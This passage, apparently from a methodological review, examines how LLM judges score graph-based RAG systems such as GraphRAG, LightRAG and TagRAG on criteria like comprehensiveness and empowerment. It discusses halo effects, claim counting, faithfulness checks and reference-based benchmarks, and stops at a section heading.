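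Judges do not always seem to weigh the criteria equally. In one of Tao and colleagues' comparisons, a system had a win rate of 59.6% on both comprehensiveness and diversity but only 40.4% on empowerment. These average 53.2%, yet its overall win rate was 44.7%. The judge may have given empowerment extra weight, although the totals do not show which verdicts occurred together on each question.

A judge can also consider a quality that the prompt does not list. LightRAG's prompt does not mention directness, but in the example about Indigenous perspectives, the judge called vector RAG's answer "more direct" before concluding that the "depth and breadth" of LightRAG's answer mattered more.

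### No criterion tests accuracy

None of these criteria measures whether the answer is true or whether it is faithful, meaning supported by the documents. The judge could not check faithfulness anyway, because its prompt contains only the question and the two answers. It might detect a false statement about a famous person, but it has no access to a company's internal files.

The full definition of empowerment comes closest to covering accuracy, since it includes giving reasoning and sources and not misleading the reader. A judge can see whether a claim has a reference, but it cannot open the reference to check whether it supports the claim. LightRAG's wording does not require the judge to look for references.

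An answer can also be unfaithful to its sources without containing anything false. Edge and colleagues instructed all six set-ups not to make anything up, but also to include "any relevant general knowledge". A system asked what a set of news articles says about preventive medicine could therefore add sound medical advice that appears in none of them. The answer would then misreport what the articles say, but the judge would probably rate it as having better coverage.

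Edge and colleagues left faithfulness out because they designed the criteria for global questions, and they regarded faithfulness as one of several standard measures that are generic to vector RAG and "not relevant to global sensemaking". They also pointed out that vector RAG can mislead by presenting a sample of retrieved facts as a summary of the whole collection. A faithfulness check would miss this, because every fact in the answer might be in the documents. Vector RAG's list of themes for the Russian and Ukrainian news could have passed such a check even though it left out the war.

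This shows that faithfulness is not enough for a global question, but it still matters. A list of themes can misrepresent the documents, and Edge and colleagues warn that inaccurate answers could lead to bad decisions. They left fabrication rates for later work. They did count the factual claims in each answer, but a count does not show whether the claims are true.

The defence is weaker for LightRAG. Guo and colleagues used only these criteria to measure the quality of its answers, and in their limitations section they discuss images, audio and changes over time, but not accuracy.

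BenchmarkQED checks accuracy separately from the pairwise comparison. Microsoft's documentation describes one mode that scores an answer against a reference, by default from 1 to 10, and another that tests it against a list of assertions. One sample assertion requires the answer to agree that Paris is the capital of France. An answer of "Lyon" would fail, but only because someone supplied the correct answer in advance.

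## Whether the criteria measure different things

A system that wins on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment has three separate strengths only if the judge can tell these qualities apart. Chehbouni and colleagues call this property discriminant validity, a term from the social sciences. A measure lacks it if its scores partly reflect a quality other than the one it is named after. In the comparison about entertainment news, one answer won on all three criteria largely because of a single long list of names. Published win rates summarise thousands of verdicts, so they give some idea of how typical that is.

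### Where GraphRAG's results diverge

Edge and colleagues compared vector RAG with five systems that draw on the whole collection. Four are versions of GraphRAG, and the fifth summarises without a graph. The table gives their win rates against vector RAG as rounded percentages, with podcasts before the slash and news articles after it.

| System | Comprehensiveness | Diversity | Empowerment | Directness |
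|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, broadest summaries | 72 / 72 | 77 / 62 | 43 / 43 | 35 / 41 |
| GraphRAG, one level more detailed | 75 / 75 | 75 / 65 | 48 / 51 | 40 / 45 |
| GraphRAG, two levels more detailed | 78 / 79 | 81 / 71 | 51 / 50 | 40 / 45 |
| GraphRAG, most detailed summaries | 79 / 79 | 81 / 69 | 49 / 50 | 40 / 46 |
| Summarisation without a graph | 83 / 80 | 82 / 67 | 58 / 53 | 44 / 46 |

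All five systems won clearly on comprehensiveness and diversity. All five lost on directness, and nine of those ten losses were statistically significant. Most empowerment results were close to 50%, and seven of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. If the judge had applied one overall preference to every criterion, the same systems could not have won on some criteria and lost on another.

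The empowerment results are more informative than the directness losses, which a judge could produce just by rewarding short answers. The definition of empowerment does not favour short answers, yet systems that won about three quarters of the comparisons on comprehensiveness had almost no advantage on empowerment. The judge was not choosing at random, although random verdicts would also average 50%. The version of GraphRAG with the broadest summaries lost significantly on empowerment in both collections, and summarisation without a graph won significantly on the podcasts.

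Comprehensiveness and diversity are harder to separate because vector RAG lost on both, but comparisons among the other systems help. On the news articles, the version of GraphRAG with the broadest summaries had a win rate of 52% for comprehensiveness against the version one level more detailed, which is not a significant difference. Its win rates of 40% for diversity and 42% for empowerment did reflect significant differences.

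On the podcasts, the same version had a win rate of 50.24% against graph-free summarisation on both comprehensiveness and diversity, but 41% on empowerment. The win rates for any two target criteria therefore differ in at least one comparison.

Different win rates across the criteria do not show that each criterion measures the quality it is named after. They would also differ if comprehensiveness depended on the number of topics in an answer and empowerment on the number of quotations. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also found that a judge can be very consistent and still respond weakly when the quality it is assessing changes.

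### What decides LightRAG's overall winner

Guo and colleagues published a conference version of their paper in November 2025 with new win rates, and LightRAG's overall results against GraphRAG are slightly lower than in the earlier version. Every percentage in the new results is a multiple of 0.4, so each is probably a share of 250 verdicts, with 125 questions judged once in each order of the two answers.

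LightRAG's win rates against GraphRAG, in percent, were:

| Collection | Comprehensiveness | Diversity | Empowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 54.4 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| Computer science | 51.6 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Legal | 51.6 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 52.8 |
| Mixed | 49.6 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |

Leads this small might not survive a stricter test. LightRAG's large advantage on diversity has almost no effect on the overall result. On every collection, its overall win rate is within 1.2 points of its win rate for comprehensiveness and at least 7.2 points below its win rate for diversity.

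The rest of the published results follow the same pattern. Guo and colleagues compared LightRAG with four other systems, and compared three cut-down versions of LightRAG with vector RAG, each on four collections, making 28 comparisons in all. On average, the overall win rate differs from the win rate for comprehensiveness by 0.8 points, from that for empowerment by 1.8 and from that for diversity by 6.8. The difference between the overall and comprehensiveness win rates is never more than 2 points.

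Comprehensiveness may decide the overall verdict, either because the judge gives it the most weight or because it comes first in the prompt. Or the judge may take a majority vote across the three criteria. In that case, if the same answer usually wins on both comprehensiveness and empowerment, diversity would rarely change the result.

These two rules give the same overall winner in most cases. Suppose that answer A wins on comprehensiveness:

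| Diversity | Empowerment | Winner if comprehensiveness decides | Winner if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| A | B | A | A |
| B | A | A | A |
| B | B | A | B |

Only the last row can distinguish the rules. A researcher would need the separate verdicts on each question to use it, but Guo and colleagues published only averages.

In the agriculture comparison, the averages do not show how often the criteria agreed. Out of 250 verdicts, LightRAG won 136 on comprehensiveness, 193 on diversity, 147 on empowerment and 137 on overall quality. These totals are compatible with a wide range of overlaps, though the extremes are unrealistic. A majority vote of the three specific criteria could have given LightRAG anything from 113 to 238 overall wins. The totals for comprehensiveness and overall quality differ by only one win, but the two verdicts could have disagreed up to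 227 times, with losses on some questions offsetting wins on others.

With one further assumption, the totals slightly favour comprehensiveness over a majority vote as an explanation of the overall verdicts. LightRAG won 11 more verdicts on empowerment than on comprehensiveness, so the verdicts on these two criteria must have differed at least 11 times. In those cases, the majority depends on diversity. If LightRAG won on diversity in 77% of them, as it did in general, a majority vote would give it at least 144 overall wins. It actually had 137, close to its 136 wins on comprehensiveness.

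The same calculation predicts too many overall wins for computer science and law, by about four and six respectively. But the assumption could easily be wrong. If diversity tended to go to the same answer as comprehensiveness when comprehensiveness and empowerment went to different answers, a majority vote would fit the totals much better.

Against vector RAG on computer science, the cut-down version of LightRAG that retrieves no original text had win rates of 55.2% for diversity, 56.8% for empowerment, and 60.8% for both comprehensiveness and overall quality. On agriculture, its win rates were 68.0% for empowerment, 75.2% for comprehensiveness and 74.4% overall, which suggests that empowerment alone does not decide the overall verdict either. These diversity and empowerment rates are only 10 to 18 verdicts in 250 below the comprehensiveness and overall rates.

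The judge's overall preference could also influence its verdicts on the individual criteria. The judge writes its overall verdict last, but it reads both answers before it writes anything, so a preference for one answer may already affect its verdict on comprehensiveness, the broadest of the three criteria. Changing the order of the criteria in the prompt, or asking for the overall winner in a separate call, would test this better than data on individual questions, which would not settle it.

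### A different pattern in TagRAG's results

Tao and colleagues used LightRAG's criteria to compare TagRAG with four other RAG systems and with three language models that answered without retrieval. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each judged every pair in both orders. The table shows TagRAG's win rates in percent, averaged across the judges, both orders and the four collections.

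| Opponent | Comprehensiveness | Diversity | Empowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 89.3 | 94.1 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| GraphRAG | 75.6 | 80.2 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| LightRAG | 87.0 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| MiniRAG | 63.0 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no retrieval | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no retrieval | 71.5 | 66.6 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no retrieval | 49.2 | 51.2 | 37.5 | 45.5 |

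The overall win rate is again almost the same as the comprehensiveness win rate against GraphRAG and LightRAG. Against vector RAG and the two Qwen models, it is closer to the empowerment win rate, and for the Qwen models it is about 10 and 13 points below comprehensiveness. Against Llama, it is closer to comprehensiveness, though still well below it.

TagRAG won 58.0% of the overall verdicts against Qwen3-30B-A3B. It would have won 71.5% if comprehensiveness alone had decided them. A majority vote across the three criteria would have given it about 70% if the verdicts on the three criteria were independent of each other, and about 67% if they overlapped as much as the totals allow. The judges seem to have given considerable weight to empowerment, or to something else that the Qwen model's answers did well.

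One possible reason is that Tao and colleagues' prompt, unlike LightRAG's, does not tie the overall verdict to the three criteria. The three judges may also use different rules to reach that verdict. If one followed comprehensiveness and the other two followed empowerment, their average would not describe any of them. Whatever the reason, the close link between overall quality and comprehensiveness in LightRAG's results is not a general property of the rubric.

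The criterion chosen as the main result can change which system wins. Against Llama, TagRAG was slightly ahead on diversity, but it was slightly behind on comprehensiveness, clearly behind on empowerment, and behind overall.

### Why similar verdicts do not prove a halo effect

Good answers are often good in several ways, so the same answer may deserve to win on every criterion. A system that finds more of the relevant text, for example, can cover more aspects of a question, report more points of view and give the reader more evidence. A win on every criterion is therefore not enough to show a halo effect, in which a general impression of the answer influences each verdict. Psychologists first described this effect in human raters.

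When Tao and colleagues replaced the model behind all the systems with a much smaller one, GLM-Edge-1.5B, most of TagRAG's rivals produced very poor answers. On the agriculture collection, TagRAG then beat LightRAG in 100% of comparisons on all three criteria and overall. These matching verdicts do not suggest a halo effect, because a very poor answer deserves to lose on every criterion.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score that a judge gives answer $i$ on criterion $k$. It consists of the answer's real quality on that criterion, $q_{ik}$, the judge's general impression of the answer, $h_i$, and random error, $e_{ik}$:

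$$s_{ik} = q_{ik} + h_i + e_{ik}.$$

If the impression and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the real qualities, and the errors on different criteria are also unrelated, the covariance between the scores on two criteria is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(q_1, q_2) + \operatorname{Var}(h).$$

The covariance measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. It is large if the real qualities tend to occur together (the first term on the right) or if the general impression varies a lot between answers (the second term). The scores alone give only the sum of the two terms. In practice, the impression also depends partly on real quality, which makes the terms even harder to separate.

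Human ratings can be just as closely related. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies. Correct replies may be more helpful, or the raters may not have separated the two qualities. Either way, a language model that reproduced this correlation would match the human ratings well.

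To detect a halo effect, researchers must either estimate how the qualities are actually related or change how the judge works while keeping the answers the same.

### Halo in essay scoring

The most detailed test of this kind is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit in which 12 models scored 977 student essays, written in Portuguese as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Pre-registered means that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection began. Each model gave an essay separate scores for five competencies in a single reply.

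Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured halo as the average correlation between the parts of the scores that the model does not explain. The measure is high if a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency tends to do the same on the other four.

The judges averaged 0.26 on this measure, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Their unadjusted scores correlated much more strongly, from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli does not count those correlations as evidence of halo, because students who write well in one respect often write well in others.

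The original plan was to compare these results with those of trained human raters, who had scored two sets of English essays. The humans' halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, and pooling the two gave a baseline of 0.148. The models exceeded this baseline by slightly more than the 0.10 margin set in advance, which seemed to show that they were more prone to halo than people.

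But the humans and the models had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together. This follow-up covered 11 models because the provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth.

| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
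|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. On set 7, none exceeded even the less halo-prone one.

The follow-up reversed the original result, but Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The follow-up was not pre-registered, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted it. The measure is also unstable. For the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the models' scores. The values from one study therefore cannot serve as a standard for another.

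The models may show a substantial halo effect even if it is no larger than people's. Their medians on the English essays were well above zero. Each criterion counts as separate evidence under the rubric for long answers, and matching human raters is not enough to justify this if those raters also confuse the criteria.

In the 2024 experiments, models also confused separately defined criteria, but those models are now old. Chehbouni and colleagues cite later work by Feuer and colleagues (2025) that supports those results and also found that judges have strong hidden preferences about which criteria matter. Such preferences would help explain why the overall verdict sometimes follows comprehensiveness and sometimes empowerment.

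### One criterion at a time or all together

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper models score the same Portuguese essays again, with each competency in a separate call and without access to the scores they had already given. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

Because the essays and the models stayed the same, this is better evidence than any comparison of published win rates. It suggests that a large part of the unexplained correlation came from asking for all the scores together. Some of the drop may instead come from random variation between the separate calls, which also lowers correlations. The remaining halo is not surprising, since a model's overall assessment of an essay can influence each score even when the scores are requested separately.

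If this carries over to pairwise comparisons, LightRAG's verdicts, which come in a single reply, should be more alike across criteria than GraphRAG's, which come from separate calls. The published results are consistent with that. Against vector RAG, LightRAG's win rates for comprehensiveness and empowerment are identical on agriculture and law, and differ by 0.4 points on computer science and 4 points on the mixed collection. In Edge and colleagues' results, the same two criteria differ by 23 to 30 points in every comparison with vector RAG.

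There are possible explanations besides the separate calls. LightRAG's prompt also has a shorter definition of empowerment and does not allow ties, and the systems, documents and judge models differ. To isolate the effect of separate calls, a researcher would need to have the same model judge the same pairs of answers in both formats, using the same definitions.

Separate calls would be a poor remedy if they made the verdicts less accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether they do, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had already rated, including essays, dialogues and long answers. Each model rated the texts one criterion at a time, and eight days later rated them again with the whole rubric in one request. The models rated each text on its own rather than comparing pairs.

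Of the 27 comparisons between the two formats, 16 showed that their accuracy was within 5 points of each other, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four showed significant differences, two in each direction. Using the whole rubric raised both Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on essays by English learners by about 6 points. It lowered Luna's accuracy on long answers to everyday questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's accuracy on assistant replies by 4.5 points. Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for multiple tests.

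Accuracy was similar across formats, but many individual verdicts changed. Switching format changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Verdicts can also change when a model repeats the same task, so Rao and Callison-Burch sent about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests again. This changed 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's. On those repeated texts, switching format changed more verdicts than rerunning did for all three models, although updates to the models during the eight days may have contributed.

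When Luna saw the whole rubric, its accuracy on the learners' essays rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. Because some of the changes cancelled out, a single accuracy figure for all the criteria would show only a modest improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch do not report whether the verdicts on different criteria became more alike, so their results show that the format affects individual verdicts but not whether it creates a halo effect.

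Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests in this experiment, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations for each criterion, which the models have to write in either format.

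## Checks against counted facts and reference answers

A judge that keeps its criteria separate could still be wrong about which answer covers more. Edge and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they counted the facts in the answers from their first instead of asking for a preference.

They counted claims, meaning statements that explicitly present verifiable facts. Their example is a sentence saying that California and New York implemented incentives for renewable energy, "highlighting the broader importance of sustainability in policy decisions". It contains two claims, one about each state. The remark about sustainability does not count because it is an interpretation.

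Edge and colleagues extracted the claims with a tool called Claimify. After removing duplicates within each answer, they had 47,075 claims from 1,500 answers, or about 31 per answer. They measured comprehensiveness by the average number of claims in a system's answers. For diversity, they grouped similar claims into clusters and took the average number of clusters.

### How the clusters work

The clustering depends on a distance between claims. If two claims have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order has $L$ words, the distance is

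$$d = 1 - \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Take three claims of five words each:

- A: The city banned plastic bags.
- B: The city banned plastic straws.
- C: The council banned carrier bags.

A and B share four words in order, so their distance is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. A and C are 0.4 apart, and B and C are 0.6 apart. The algorithm starts with each claim in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters first, so A and B join. It merges two clusters only if their most distant claims are within a chosen threshold. C is 0.6 from B, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves two clusters and 0.7 leaves one. Edge and colleagues reported results for four thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.8.

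This distance compares words rather than meanings, so at a threshold of 0.5 the algorithm groups A with B, even though A and C describe much the same ban. Separate clusters also need not represent separate perspectives, since ten facts from one side's account of a war could form ten clusters.

| System | Claims per answer (podcasts / news) | Clusters per answer at threshold 0.5 (podcasts / news) |
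|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, broadest summaries | 32.2 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 23.4 |
| GraphRAG, one level more detailed | 32.2 / 32.5 | 22.6 / 21.9 |
| GraphRAG, two levels more detailed | 32.5 / 31.6 | 22.5 / 21.9 |
| GraphRAG, most detailed summaries | 32.3 / 33.1 | 21.9 / 22.1 |
| Summarisation without a graph | 31.4 / 32.9 | 21.1 / 21.8 |
| Vector RAG | 26.5 / 25.2 | 18.6 / 17.9 |

Every method that draws on the whole collection produced significantly more claims than vector RAG, which agrees with the judge's verdicts on comprehensiveness. The counts supported the verdicts on diversity less well. On the podcasts, all four versions of GraphRAG had significantly more clusters of claims than vector RAG at every threshold. On the news articles, only the version with the broadest summaries did, although the judge had found all four more diverse.

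The counts do not support the judge's finer distinctions. Edge and colleagues found no significant differences in the number of claims or clusters among the five whole-collection methods, but the judge often clearly favored one over another. On the news articles, the version of GraphRAG with the broadest summaries had the most clusters at every threshold, yet each of the other three versions beat it on diversity, with win rates of 59% to 60%. The judge also rated the version with the second most detailed summaries as more comprehensive than the one with the most detailed, by 59% to 41%, although its answers contained fewer claims on average. These preferences may reflect an aspect of coverage that the counts don't measure, such as which facts mattered, or they may reflect something other than coverage.

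### Agreement on individual questions

Edge and colleagues also checked whether the judge and the counts picked the same answer in each pair. They used only the pairs with a majority winner, which were 33% of the total for comprehensiveness and 39% for diversity. The judge's choice matched the claim count in 78% of these pairs and the cluster count in 69% to 70%, depending on the threshold.

The published figures cover only the pairs on which the judge was most decided. They exclude the other pairs because exact ties in the counts were rare, and the results depended heavily on how small a difference was treated as a tie.

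Edge and colleagues call this "moderately strong alignment". If each measure's choice were a coin toss, the two would agree half the time, but they will agree more often if both simply tend to favour the same system. For example, if the judge and the counts each favoured GraphRAG over vector RAG on 80% of questions, independently of each other, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of questions.

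Most of the decided pairs probably included vector RAG, where both measures tend to favor the same system. The agreement on diversity could therefore be little more than agreement about which system is generally better. The 78% agreement on comprehensiveness is harder to explain this way. Agreement rates for each pair of systems would help test this explanation, but Edge and colleagues give only the combined figures.

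### Longer answers hold more claims

A longer answer has room for more claims, and more claims tend to form more clusters. The judge may also favour longer answers. These measures could therefore agree because they all rise with length. Edge and colleagues do not report answer lengths or control for them, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

Their figures allow a rough adjustment of the diversity measure for the number of claims. At a threshold of 0.5, vector RAG had 0.71 clusters per claim on the news articles, while the other systems had between 0.66 and 0.69. On the podcasts, it had 0.70, and the others had between 0.67 and 0.72. Per claim, vector RAG's answers were about as varied as the rest. This comparison somewhat favours short answers, since each new claim is more likely to resemble an earlier one as an answer grows. Still, it suggests that the other systems' extra clusters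 came mostly from making more claims.

Dividing the number of facts by the answer's length would not settle which answer is better either, because someone who asks for an overview of a thousand articles may prefer 32 facts to 26, even if they take longer to read. A fairer test would give every system the same word limit and then count the facts.

The number of claims also depends on the extractor. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), who also co-wrote the GraphRAG paper, describes how Claimify works. The tool splits an answer into sentences, and a language model removes anything unverifiable. If a sentence is ambiguous and the context does not resolve it, Claimify discards the whole sentence. The model then breaks the remaining sentences into claims that make sense on their own.

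Claimify extracted claims from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, and 99% of the claims followed from the text of the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson also split sentences into separate pieces of information and tested whether the claims covered the verifiable pieces and left out the rest. Claimify did this correctly for 87.9% of the pieces.

The definition of a single claim is much less certain. In the same evaluation, Claimify produced 12,406 claims, while three other extractors produced 7,420, 22,786 and 27,717. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural place to stop dividing a sentence into claims. For example, "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also implies that California exists and that at least one state has such a ban.

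A different extractor would change every system's total, but it would affect the ranking only if it treated some systems' writing differently. Lists could cause this. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be advice, which does not count, or a report of what a company did, which does. If the sentence introducing the list falls outside the text that Claimify uses as context, Claimify may be unable to distinguish the two.

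### Whether the extra claims are true

Edge and colleagues counted the claims without checking them against the documents. Claimify's 99% figure shows only that the claims match the answer, not that the documents support them.

Later work gives some idea of how many claims in GraphRAG's answers lack support. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, used GraphRAG to answer 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. They extracted 560 claims from the answers with Claimify, and five people checked them against the articles. About a quarter of the claims that received a clear label were not fully supported. (This share follows from the results of INFUSE, one of the automatic checkers in the study. It rejected almost every claim and was right in 24.6% of its rejections.)

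A claim labeled "not fully supported" may still be true, because the label covers claims that the articles only hint at and would cover accurate general knowledge that appears in none of them. But a quarter of GraphRAG's 32 claims is 8, and its lead over vector RAG in the earlier experiment was only 6 to 9 claims. If a quarter of vector RAG's claims also lacked support, GraphRAG would keep its lead, with about 24 supported claims to 19 or 20. If all of vector RAG's claims had support, GraphRAG would fall slightly behind. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test vector RAG, so it is unknown which system makes more supported claims.

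Checking each claim against the text that the system retrieved takes less work. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) measures faithfulness this way, and separately measures how much of the relevant knowledge in a reference answer the system covers. The faithfulness check is weaker when the retrieved text is a community summary, because a model wrote that too. If the model invented something while summarising, an answer that repeats it will look faithful. Metropolitansky and Larson avoid this by tracing each claim back through the summaries to the original articles.

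*Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) uses the pairwise rubric to compare GraphRAG and LightRAG with GPT-4o on 70 questions from professional researchers. It states that its first four criteria, which include comprehensiveness, do not assess accuracy, and that accuracy is very hard to assess without domain experts.

### Starting from the facts in the sources

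Counting claims treats every fact in an answer as a gain. The opposite approach is to list the facts that an answer should contain and see how many are there. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, do this with a set of source texts. If the answer covers $n_{\text{in}}$ of the relevant facts in the sources and misses $n_{\text{out}}$, its score is

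$$S = \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Suppose the sources contain ten relevant facts, and an answer's score is the share of them it covers. An answer that makes 12 claims and covers six of the facts scores 0.6. An answer that makes 40 claims but covers only four scores 0.4, although it would rank far higher by claim count. Padding and invented facts do not affect the score, so evaluators still need to check separately whether the claims are true.

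Dejl and colleagues tested three ways of finding the covered and missing facts:

- **Comparing statements.** A language model breaks the answer and the sources into short statements and removes irrelevant ones. It then decides whether any statement in the answer implies each statement from the sources.
- **Asking questions.** The model writes questions about the texts, answers them separately from the system's answer and from each source, and compares the results.
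- **Reading everything at once.** The model receives the question, the sources and the answer together, and lists what the answer covers and what it misses.

Testing these methods required answers whose completeness was already known. One of the two datasets pairs contradictory passages from Wikipedia with answers to questions about the contradiction. People had labelled whether each answer used information from both passages, one or neither. A score was correct if it was exactly 1 for both, exactly 0 for neither, and between 0 and 1 for one. This test is fairly coarse, since any score from 0.01 to 0.99 would be correct for an answer that used one passage.

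Over both datasets, the simplest method, reading everything at once, did best. It matched the labels at a rate of 0.85 with its best model, while asking questions reached 0.81. Comparing statements was the least reliable, probably because the model saw each statement without its context. However, the question method depended much less on the choice of model, and irrelevant details in longer texts could interfere with the simplest method.

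Dejl and colleagues then scored five models' answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, using three web texts as sources for each question. Both of the better methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 with one method and 0.71 with the other, probably because the question method divides the sources into more facts. The scores can rank systems, but a score of 0.71 does not mean that an answer contains 71% of what a reader needs.

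Applying this to a global question would be difficult. With 30 statements in an answer and 200 in the sources, the first method needs 51,800 comparisons, and a million-token collection contains far more than 200 statements. The simplest method would need a model that can read the entire collection reliably. Researchers could instead use only the most relevant passages as sources, but if they searched for those passages in the same way as vector RAG, the list of expected facts would favour vector RAG. They would still have to choose which facts matter, as with any reference answer to a global question.

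### Questions with known answers

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* tests the systems on questions with known correct answers. One of its benchmarks, MultiHop-RAG, is also the source of the news articles in the GraphRAG experiments. Some of the benchmark's questions cannot be answered from the articles, and the correct response to these is that there is not enough information.

The tests included two ways of using GraphRAG. Local search retrieves entities and relations relevant to the question, along with detailed summaries, while global search retrieves only high-level summaries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

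| System | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |

On the unanswerable questions, global search was right only 19.27% of the time, against 96.01% for vector RAG. It did better than vector RAG on questions that compare reports or concern time. Without the unanswerable questions, global search would have led by about 70% to 63%.

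The pairwise rubric would probably reward global search for this failure. If one answer says the articles do not contain the information and the other gives five detailed paragraphs, the second is likely to win on comprehensiveness and diversity. It may well win on empowerment too, because a judge without the articles cannot tell that the paragraphs have no basis. A claim count would also favour the second answer, since the first makes almost no claims.

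The size of the gap may depend on which model writes the answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, local search's deficit on the unanswerable questions shrank from 15.9 points to 2.7. A stronger model might help global search in the same way.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* also controls for the length of the retrieved text, though not of the answers. On MultiHop-RAG, local search gave the model 9,770 tokens per question, while vector RAG gave it 3,631. When vector RAG retrieved about as much text as local search, its overall accuracy with the larger model rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, close to local search's 71.2%. Local search still led by about 5 points on temporal questions, so the amount of retrieved text doesn't fully explain its advantage there.

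Global search did much worse than vector RAG on benchmarks with short factual answers. Its F1 score was 54.5 on Natural Questions, against 64.8 for vector RAG, and 45.2 against 60.0 on HotpotQA. These are arguably unfair tests of a method for broad questions, because high-level summaries leave out details. But on HotpotQA, the retrieved text contained the correct answer in 88.6% of cases for both systems. The model may have failed to pick out one fact from a broad summary, or the right words may have appeared there by chance.

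The global search in these tests also differs from the original. It selects summaries by their similarity to the question, whereas Edge and colleagues' system drafts partial answers from all the summaries at the chosen level. These tests suit vector RAG, but Edge and colleagues designed their own questions to avoid specific facts, which puts vector RAG at a disadvantage.

The unanswerable questions are a fairer test than the short factual ones. A system for exploring a large collection does not need to be the best way to look up a date, but it should be able to indicate when the collection does not contain an answer.

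### Summaries with human references

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* also covers four summarisation benchmarks with human-written reference summaries, so a judge's preferences can be compared with how close each summary is to a human one. One measure of closeness, ROUGE-2 recall, is the share of adjacent word pairs in the reference that also occur in the system's summary. The scores are low because two people rarely phrase a summary the same way. The win rates below are averages over both orders of presenting the answers.

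| Measure | QMSum (meetings) | ODSum-story (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 recall, vector RAG | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| ROUGE-2 recall, global search | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Global search's win rate on comprehensiveness, GPT-4o | 29% | 16% |
| Global search's win rate on comprehensiveness, GPT-5.4 | 3% | 8% |
| Global search's win rate on diversity, GPT-4o | 91% | 79% |
| Global search's win rate on diversity, GPT-5.4 | 57% | 54% |

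Vector RAG's summaries contained almost twice as many of the references' word pairs, and both judges rated them more comprehensive. This agreement supports the comprehensiveness criterion better than the claim counts do, because the references show what people thought a summary should include. Most of the questions in these benchmarks concern particular people or events, which suits vector RAG.

The two reference-based measures do not always rank the two systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, a benchmark of questions about single stories, vector RAG scored higher on ROUGE-2, but global search scored higher on BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording (F1 of 83.3 against 77.6). On the other three benchmarks, vector RAG scored higher on both measures.

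The reference answers are a weak check on the diversity verdicts, because a valid point of view that is missing from the reference gets no credit and lowers precision. Global search could therefore have given more diverse answers and still scored lower. It could also have won on diversity by including material that was not needed to answer the question, and neither ROUGE-2 nor BERTScore can distinguish these two cases.

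## Experiments on order, length and repetition

Unlike reference scores, experiments can help show why a judge preferred an answer. Researchers keep the answers the same, or nearly the same, and change something that should not affect the verdict, such as which answer comes first. If the verdict changes, something other than quality influenced it.

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind on graph-based RAG, starting with a self-comparison.

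### A system that beat itself

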